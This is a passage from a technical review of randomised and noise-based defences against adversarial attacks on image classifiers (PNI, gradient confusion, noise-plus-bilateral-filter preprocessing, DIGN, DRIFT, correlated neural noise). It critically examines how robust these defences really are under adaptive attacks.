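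| Random self-ensemble | 83.4% | 19.8% | 18.7% | 23.4% | 20.5% |
| Input noise of 0.01 | 90.6% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 22.7% | 12.4% |

The attacks' success rates on PNI are low, and they probably still overstate the attacks' effect, because they seem to include images that the network got wrong before any attack. PNI misclassifies about 15% of clean images. Sign-OPT's success rate on PNI was 18.1% after 2,000 queries and the same after 10,000.

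But an ordinary network with slight noise added to its input pixels did about as well, even though it has almost no resistance to a white-box attack. The attacks failed because the returned labels were unreliable, so their failure is little evidence of how many adversarial examples exist. The CIFAR-10 test also lacked an adversarially trained network without noise. Byun and colleagues did include one on ImageNet, and three decision-based attacks with 20,000 queries succeeded against it on 32% to 36% of images, compared with 7% to 8% for an ordinary network with input noise. They left PNI out of the ImageNet tests because they expected it to reduce clean accuracy too much.

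### The case against randomness

A noisy network gives the attacker another option, which is simply to try again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "nag factor". If a network classifies an image correctly with probability $p$ on each independent run, it gets all of $N$ runs right with probability $p^N$. An image that fails 10% of the time will fail at least once in 20 tries with probability

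$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Retrying the same image can produce new errors if the network redraws its noise for each query. A network with fixed noise gives the same answer every time, so if it gets 10% of images wrong on the first try, it still gets only 10% wrong after 20. This difference matters when one success is enough and failed attempts have few consequences, as when someone is trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter. Retrying requires no optimisation and no access to the network's scores.

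Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness contributes to white-box robustness by reusing the same noise for every prediction in three randomised defences. Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, was about equally robust with fixed and fresh noise once it used five or more copies. The robustness of a defence based on an energy model was nearly unchanged. A diffusion-based defence scored 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with three, matching its score with fresh noise.

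They infer that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic parts of these defences. For the diffusion defence, though, 21 points depended on changing the noise. Some of that may be real protection, and some may be due to a weak attack, as Liu and Wei later argued about the same kind of defence.

Lucas and colleagues concede that randomness helps defend against query attacks, but they count this as a drawback for evaluation. Black-box attacks are a standard way to expose misleading gradients, and a random defence makes them unreliable for that purpose. PNI's ZOO test is an example.

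A defender can't easily combine the advantages of fixed and fresh noise. If every query gets the same noise, it shifts the two outputs an attacker compares in a similar way, so it mostly cancels and no longer hides small changes. If every query gets fresh noise, the attacker can retry until the model happens to make a mistake. Averaging several runs before answering, as random self-ensemble does, makes such a mistake less likely, but it also gives the attacker more accurate scores, as Qin and colleagues point out. How much retrying would help against PNI depends on how often its answer to the same image changes between runs, which its designers didn't report.

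### Misleading scores without noise

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, objected that most defences against query attacks rely on randomness in the outputs, which a determined attacker can average out or overcome with more queries. Their gradient confusion defence is deterministic. It leaves the classifier unchanged and alters the probabilities it returns.

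Let $f$ be the gap between the two highest probabilities, and $\tilde f$ the same gap in the altered output. For each query, the defence looks for altered probabilities $\tilde y$ that make the two gradients point in directions as different as possible:

$$\min_{\tilde y}\; \big\langle \nabla_x f,\, \nabla_x \tilde f \big\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat y - \tilde y\|_1 \le 0.5$$

Here $\hat y$ is the original output. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so clean accuracy doesn't change. The problem is hard to solve exactly, so the defence uses an approximation based on how the network's outputs respond to each pixel. On ImageNet it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time.

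On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries, the Square attack succeeded on 99.4% of images without a defence, 80.5% with input noise of 0.01 and 30.7% with gradient confusion. The successful attacks against gradient confusion took 11 queries on average, so most of the failed ones seem to have stopped making progress rather than merely needed more queries. An attack designed to recover when it stops making progress might do better.

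Javeri and colleagues tried two adapted versions of Square on an ImageNet transformer, and neither did better than ordinary Square, which succeeded on 33.8% of images. The version that averaged over random draws succeeded on 24.0%, and the other, called Pendulum, succeeded on 30.1%. Averaging can't be expected to help when repeated queries return identical scores, and these results give little evidence of how well the defence would withstand an attacker who has studied it.

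The defence also distorts the classifier's output probabilities considerably. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes summed to an average of 0.58 per image, out of a maximum of 2. This is a problem for users who need to know how confident the classifier is.

Because the predicted class never changes, a decision-based attack works exactly as it would on the undefended network. Nguyen and colleagues tested an earlier defence that also alters scores while preserving labels. Under SignFlip, an attack that uses only labels, a ResNet-50 kept 20.4% accuracy with the defence and 20.5% without it. Adding noise to the input raised accuracy to 85.5%. In the same experiments, RayS, another label-only attack, reduced accuracy more than the score-based attacks did, so hiding or falsifying the scores isn't enough.

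## Combining injected noise with filtering

Neither PNI, which adds noise, nor feature denoising, which filters, combines the two. In 2026, two teams used both in the same classifier, but applied them to the image's pixels rather than to weights or feature maps. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, CVPR 2026) presents a preprocessor that adds Gaussian noise to every pixel and then runs a bilateral filter many times. The filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths flat areas but keeps edges. Both steps run during training and in use.

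### Filaments and balls

Stalder and colleagues give a geometric argument for combining injected noise with filtering. A correctly classified image can usually be altered, within the attacker's perturbation budget, so that the network misclassifies it but a person would still classify it correctly. The volume of the region containing these altered images measures how vulnerable the original image is. They hold this volume fixed and ask which shape of region would be worst for each defence.

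An idealised filter leaves unaltered images as they are and shrinks any perturbation. If it halves every perturbation, an attacker with a budget of length $r$ can move the filtered image at most $r/2$, so misclassified points farther away are out of reach. The filter is least effective when the misclassified region is a thin filament that runs inwards from the edge of the budget towards the image. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the perturbation survives filtering, a filament of length $(1-\lambda)\,r$ comes within $\lambda r$ of the image, which is close enough for an attack to succeed.

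Noise moves the attacked image in a random direction. That usually carries it out of a thin filament but may leave it inside a thick ball, so the ball is the worst shape for noise. Stalder and colleagues bound the attack's chance of success by

$$\Pr[\text{success}] \le 1 - 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the misclassified region, and $\sigma$ is the typical length of the noise over all pixel values together.

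An adversarial region must be both thick and close to the image to defeat injected noise and filtering together. It must also connect to the rest of the decision boundary, so part of its fixed volume forms a tunnel leading inwards, leaving less for the ball.

The joint gain can exceed the sum of the separate gains because an attacker needs only one weak spot per image. Suppose 80 out of 100 images have both a long filament and a thick ball at the edge of the budget, ten have only the filament, and ten have only the ball. The filter alone protects the ten with only a ball, noise alone protects the ten with only a filament, and the two together protect all 100.

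The theory assumes that the network classifies unaltered images with confidence, that its decision boundaries are smooth, and that it makes few mistakes just outside the attacker's budget. The last assumption fits the experiments badly. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.18 per pixel value, or a length of about 9.9 on a CIFAR-10 image, while the largest change allowed at 8/255 has a length of about 1.7. The noise therefore moves every image far outside the region that the theory describes. For these lengths, the theory's upper bound on attack success is 14%, but in the team's own test of a network with noise alone, one attack caused errors on 82% of the images that the network had classified correctly. The theory offers a reason why the two defences might complement each other, but it can't predict how much they will.

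### The gain from combining them

For the basic test, Stalder and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B0, a small network, on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The per-pixel attacks had a budget of about 8/255. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The averaged attack is 50-step PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), using two noise draws per step.

| Preprocessor | Clean | FGSM | APGD | Averaged PGD | APGD, overall size limited | Carlini–Wagner |
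|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% | 43.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% | 47.2% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 30.8% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% | 41.8% |

When noise was injected before filtering, the joint gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains under four of the five attacks. Under APGD, the separate gains added up to 26 points and the joint gain was 36. With the filter first, the joint gain was 28 points.

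Part of this effect may come from measuring in percentage points. APGD is so much stronger than it needs to be against the undefended network that a weak defence barely raises accuracy. The filter alone raises it from 0.2% to 1.0%. Once noise has brought many images close to being classified correctly under attack, the same small help from the filter can be enough to correct many of them. This would make the joint gain larger than the sum of the separate gains, whatever the shape of the misclassified regions.

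An attack that averaged two noise draws per step and took five times as many steps cut the combined defence's accuracy from 36.5% to 18.9%. Together, the two methods still gained 18.7 points, more than the 12.8-point sum of their separate gains. This extra gain from combining them disappeared on a ten-class subset of ImageNet with perturbations of about 4/255, where noise alone scored 36.1% under the averaged attack and the combination scored 37.1%. Stalder and colleagues suspect that each method already worked so well there that little was left to gain.

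### Against the leaderboard

Stalder and colleagues also added the preprocessor to much larger networks. They trained these networks with TRADES and added synthetic images to the training data. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its output when the attacker changes the image. The last column gives accuracy when AutoAttack averages over the noise.

| Network | No preprocessor, AutoAttack | Preprocessor, AutoAttack | Preprocessor, averaged AutoAttack |
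|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 58.3% | 67.2% | 62.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 61.6% | 69.6% | 67.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10, longer training | 64.4% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 71.4% | 74.3% | 73.0% |

The 74.3% score is 0.6 points higher than that of WideResNet-94-16, the best earlier network without a post-training addition such as MeanSparse. Stalder and colleagues estimate that their network took about 35% as much computation to train. But the lead depends on using an attack that does not account for the randomness. Under averaged AutoAttack, the score falls to 73.0%, slightly below the 73.7% of WideResNet-94-16, which is deterministic. The defence's randomness also keeps it out of the RobustBench ranking.

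Getting within a point of WideResNet-94-16 with about a third of the computation would still be useful, although clean accuracy is lower, at 90.1% against 93.7%. The figure for WideResNet-82-12 without the preprocessor comes from another team, which used three times as much synthetic data, so the 1.6-point gain in that row could be an underestimate.

Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack on their own preprocessor. It leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the filter alone, on the grounds that the noise averages to zero. This is only approximately right because a bilateral filter isn't linear, and noise changes which neighbours it treats as similar. Under this attack, the preprocessor kept an advantage of at least 5.5 points at the standard budget. It had looked especially strong against other attacks at larger budgets, but that extra advantage vanished. They think the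 filter was partly hiding useful gradients at those budgets, and that the same problem probably weakens the PGD attacks in their adversarial training.

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) came closest to an independent test in *DIGN*, where they trained their own WideResNet-28-4 with this preprocessor and a million synthetic images. It scored 59.4% under AutoAttack with 20 draws per step, three points below the original result. That is about one point above the 58.3% that Stalder and colleagues measured without the preprocessor, but the two figures come from separate training runs, so the true gain could be somewhat larger or smaller.

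### DIGN's adapters

Ye and colleagues released their own defence, DIGN, in November 2026. It starts from an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-4 and freezes all its weights. DIGN then inserts one adapter per channel before each activation function. An adapter is a tiny network that takes a single number and returns a correction to add to it. The 3,600 adapters add about 6% to the network's parameters.

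The adapters initially return zero, so the network at first behaves as it did without them. Training then changes only the adapters. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the pixels and uses PGD-10 attacks that average over four noise draws at each step. After training, Ye and colleagues insert 50 passes of a bilateral filter between the noise and the network. The resulting system makes one randomised prediction per image, without voting.

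On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Ye and colleagues report 76.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.0% for the starting network. Clean accuracy is 82.3%, almost the same as the starting network's. If this holds up, a network with six million parameters and no extra training images is more robust than the top model on RobustBench. They also tested other versions, which show where the gain comes from.

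| Version | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Starting network | 47.0% |
| Starting network with noise, no adapters | 39.0% |
| Adapters trained and tested without noise | 45.5% |
| Whole network trained from scratch with noise and adapters | 46.0% |
| DIGN without the filter | 70.0% |
| DIGN without the filter, noise off in testing | 37.4% |
| DIGN with 50 filter passes | 76.1% |

Noise and adapters each slightly reduce robustness when used alone, but together they raise it by 23 points. With the noise off, the unfiltered version loses almost half its robustness and is almost ten points less robust than the network it started from. Its clean accuracy stays at 81.9%, so the adapted network does not simply depend on the noise to recognise images. PNI's ResNet-20 showed the same pattern with its noise switched off.

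The defences that Lucas and colleagues tested were more robust with fixed noise, but Ye and colleagues removed the noise altogether, which is a harsher change. Attacking DIGN while it uses one fixed noise pattern would make the comparison fairer.

Some of the other results look too good. Ye and colleagues also ran PGD with a limit of 0.5 on the overall size of the change. This attack lowered the starting network's accuracy by 24 points and DIGN's by 0.1 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, DIGN scored 42.3% both with and without the attack. A defence can make adversarial examples rarer, but an attack that has almost no effect is more likely to be missing the ones that exist.

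### How many draws an attack needs

Ye and colleagues measured how much DIGN's gradients vary with the noise. For each of 100 images, they computed the gradient under 32 noise draws and compared every pair by its cosine, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean cosine was 0.429 for the starting network with noise alone. For DIGN without the filter it was 0.000951, so the gradient from one draw is almost useless for predicting the direction of the gradient from another.

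That number gives a rough estimate of how much averaging an attacker needs. Let $g$ be the gradient from one draw, $\mu$ the average over all possible draws, and $V$ the mean squared distance between $g$ and $\mu$. Averaging $K$ independent draws gives an estimate $\hat g_K$ with a relative squared error of

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_K - \mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2} = \frac{V}{K\,\|\mu\|^2}$$

Two independent gradients have an average inner product of $\|\mu\|^2$, and the average squared length of one is $\|\mu\|^2 + V$. If the lengths don't vary much, the mean cosine $c$ is approximately the ratio of the two, so

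$$c \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + V} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{V}{\|\mu\|^2} \approx \frac{1}{c} - 1 = \frac{1}{0.000951} - 1 \approx 1{,}050$$

The attacker therefore needs about 1,050 draws to reduce the error to the length of the gradient. With the 20 draws per step used in the main tests, the error is about seven times as long as the gradient. For the network with noise alone, the same calculation gives between one and two draws.

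This estimate applies only to the unfiltered model, treats 100 images as alike, and covers a single attack step. PGD can partly make up for poor gradient estimates by taking many steps, since each step uses new draws. That may be why more draws strengthened the attack even at numbers well below 1,000. Accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 74.9% with five draws to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30, and was still falling at the largest number tested.

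A thousand draws per step is computationally feasible. PGD-20 would need 21,000 gradients per image, or about 190 million for the 9,000 test images. That is less than half of the about 400 million needed to train the adapters, which takes 200 passes through 50,000 images with ten attack steps of four draws each.

But better estimates won't necessarily break the defence. An attacker has to choose one perturbation before the noise is drawn, and to a first approximation it can raise the average loss by at most $\varepsilon\,\|\mu\|_1$, the perturbation budget times the sum of the absolute values in the mean gradient $\mu$. If gradients from different draws are nearly perpendicular, $\mu$ is much shorter than any one of them. In DIGN it is only about 3% as long, so a perturbation that does great damage under one draw may do little under others. This would be real protection if $\mu$ were small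 enough, but that depends on its actual length, not its length relative to the individual gradients. Ye and colleagues report only the angles between gradients. If the adapters made every individual gradient 30 times as long, $\mu$ could be no shorter than before.

### Does the filter settle it?

With the 50 filter passes, accuracy under PGD-20 falls only from 80.5% with five draws to 79.7% with 30, and is almost flat after ten. If a shortage of draws were DIGN's only protection, accuracy should have kept falling, as it did without the filter.

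DIGN's 75.7% accuracy under Square, a black-box attack that needs no gradients, also supports the defence. Ye and colleagues allowed 5,000 score queries per image and averaged 20 noisy runs for each score, so the attacker had far steadier scores than in most tests of random defences. They don't report the starting network's accuracy under Square, so it is hard to tell how strong the attack was.

The 75.7% is less reassuring when compared with the white-box results, though. Accuracy was 79.6% under PGD-20 with exact gradients and 78.3% under a 100-step version with a different loss. The attack without gradients lowered accuracy more than the attacks with them, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs.

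The other adapted attack supports the same conclusion. It leaves out the noise, following Stalder and colleagues, and also treats the filter as if it changed nothing when computing gradients. Both simplifications make the gradients wrong, yet 20 steps of the attack reduced accuracy to 75.8%, nearly four points lower than PGD-20 with exact gradients. The exact gradients through 50 filter passes are probably a poor guide, and averaging more of them wouldn't help, which would also explain why the curve is flat.

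Ye and colleagues take the agreement between AutoAttack, Square and the adapted attack as support for the defence. The gaps to PGD are only three or four points and don't show that accuracy would collapse, but none of the attacks combines the two improvements that helped separately. A more convincing test would keep the noise, average the gradient over about 1,000 draws per step, and ignore the filter when computing that gradient. Until someone runs it, 76.1% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the true figure could be much lower.

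As of early December 2026, no outside team appears to have published an attack on DIGN.

### Four filters chosen at random

DIGN's divergent gradients have a precedent in *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025), a defence presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. DRIFT places four small learned filters in front of a frozen ImageNet classifier and picks one at random for each prediction, without adding noise. Each filter passes the image through two convolutions and adds the output to the image.

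Guesmi and Shafique argue that random transformations usually fail because their gradients are similar, so an attacker who averages them quickly finds a direction that works against all the transformations. DRIFT's loss therefore penalises the squared cosine between different filters' gradients, alongside terms for accuracy on clean and adversarial images. In the main test, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 40 PGD steps, a vision transformer kept 56.7% accuracy with DRIFT and 8.5% without the terms that push the gradients apart.

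Those attacks averaged over five draws at each step. In a separate experiment on the same transformer, accuracy was 57.6% with five draws, 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with 20. At 8/255, accuracy fell from 37.5% with five draws to 18.5% with 20. Guesmi and Shafique report the decline and note that it partly levels off at small budgets, but their main comparisons use the five-draw attack.

With only four filters, random sampling is an inefficient way to attack. Five random draws miss at least one filter 77% of the time, ten draws 22% and 20 draws about 1%, so attacks with few draws often optimised against only some of the filters. An attacker with full access can compute the exact average gradient by running the image through all four filters. That takes four gradients per step, fewer than the weakest attack in the experiment used. Guesmi and Shafique do not report this test, and no independent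 attack on DRIFT seems to have been published. Accuracy under the exact average would probably be no higher than the 38.6% measured with 20 draws.

### Noise shaped like an attack

The noise in both Stalder and colleagues' method and DIGN is the same in every direction. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) instead shaped the noise to match the changes attacks cause inside a network. They took the idea from the cortex, where neurons' responses vary from trial to trial in correlated ways.

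The procedure starts with an ordinarily trained network. Preble and colleagues recorded one layer's activations $x_L$ for clean images and $x'_L$ for attacked versions, and calculated the covariance of the differences:

$$C = a\,\mathrm{Cov}(x'_L - x_L)$$

The factor $a$ sets the total strength of the noise. They added Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer, froze the layers up to that point, and retrained the later ones on clean images. The noise is strongest in the directions where attacks move the activations most, so the later layers have to learn to filter those directions out.

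The main experiments used a small network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 0.16, or about 41/255, with noise of equal total strength added after the second convolutional layer. "Independent" noise varies in strength from unit to unit but is uncorrelated, much like the activation noise in PNI.

| Attack | Full covariance | Independent | Equal everywhere | No noise |
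|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| FGSM | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

Correlating the noise helped most against the strongest attacks. The best place for the noise was always one of the convolutional layers, but the advantage of correlated noise depended on which one. Under AutoPGD with a budget of 0.10, correlated noise scored 54% against 37% for independent noise when added after the second layer, but 49% against 56% after the first. Stronger noise lowered clean accuracy. In a smaller experiment with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, correlated noise again did best at well-chosen strengths.

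A covariance calculated from images with plain random noise worked about as well as one from AutoPGD, and at a budget of 0.18 it did better, with 33% against 25%. The covariance therefore didn't have to come from the attack that the network would face, and its useful structure may reflect how the network responds to small disturbances in general.

Preble and colleagues don't mention averaging gradients over noise draws, so the white-box figures may be too high. The large gap between Square and AutoPGD shows, though, that the gradients were still useful to the attacker. Even on these figures, ordinary adversarial training did better than the correlated noise, with 74% accuracy against 57% under PGD at a budget of 0.10.
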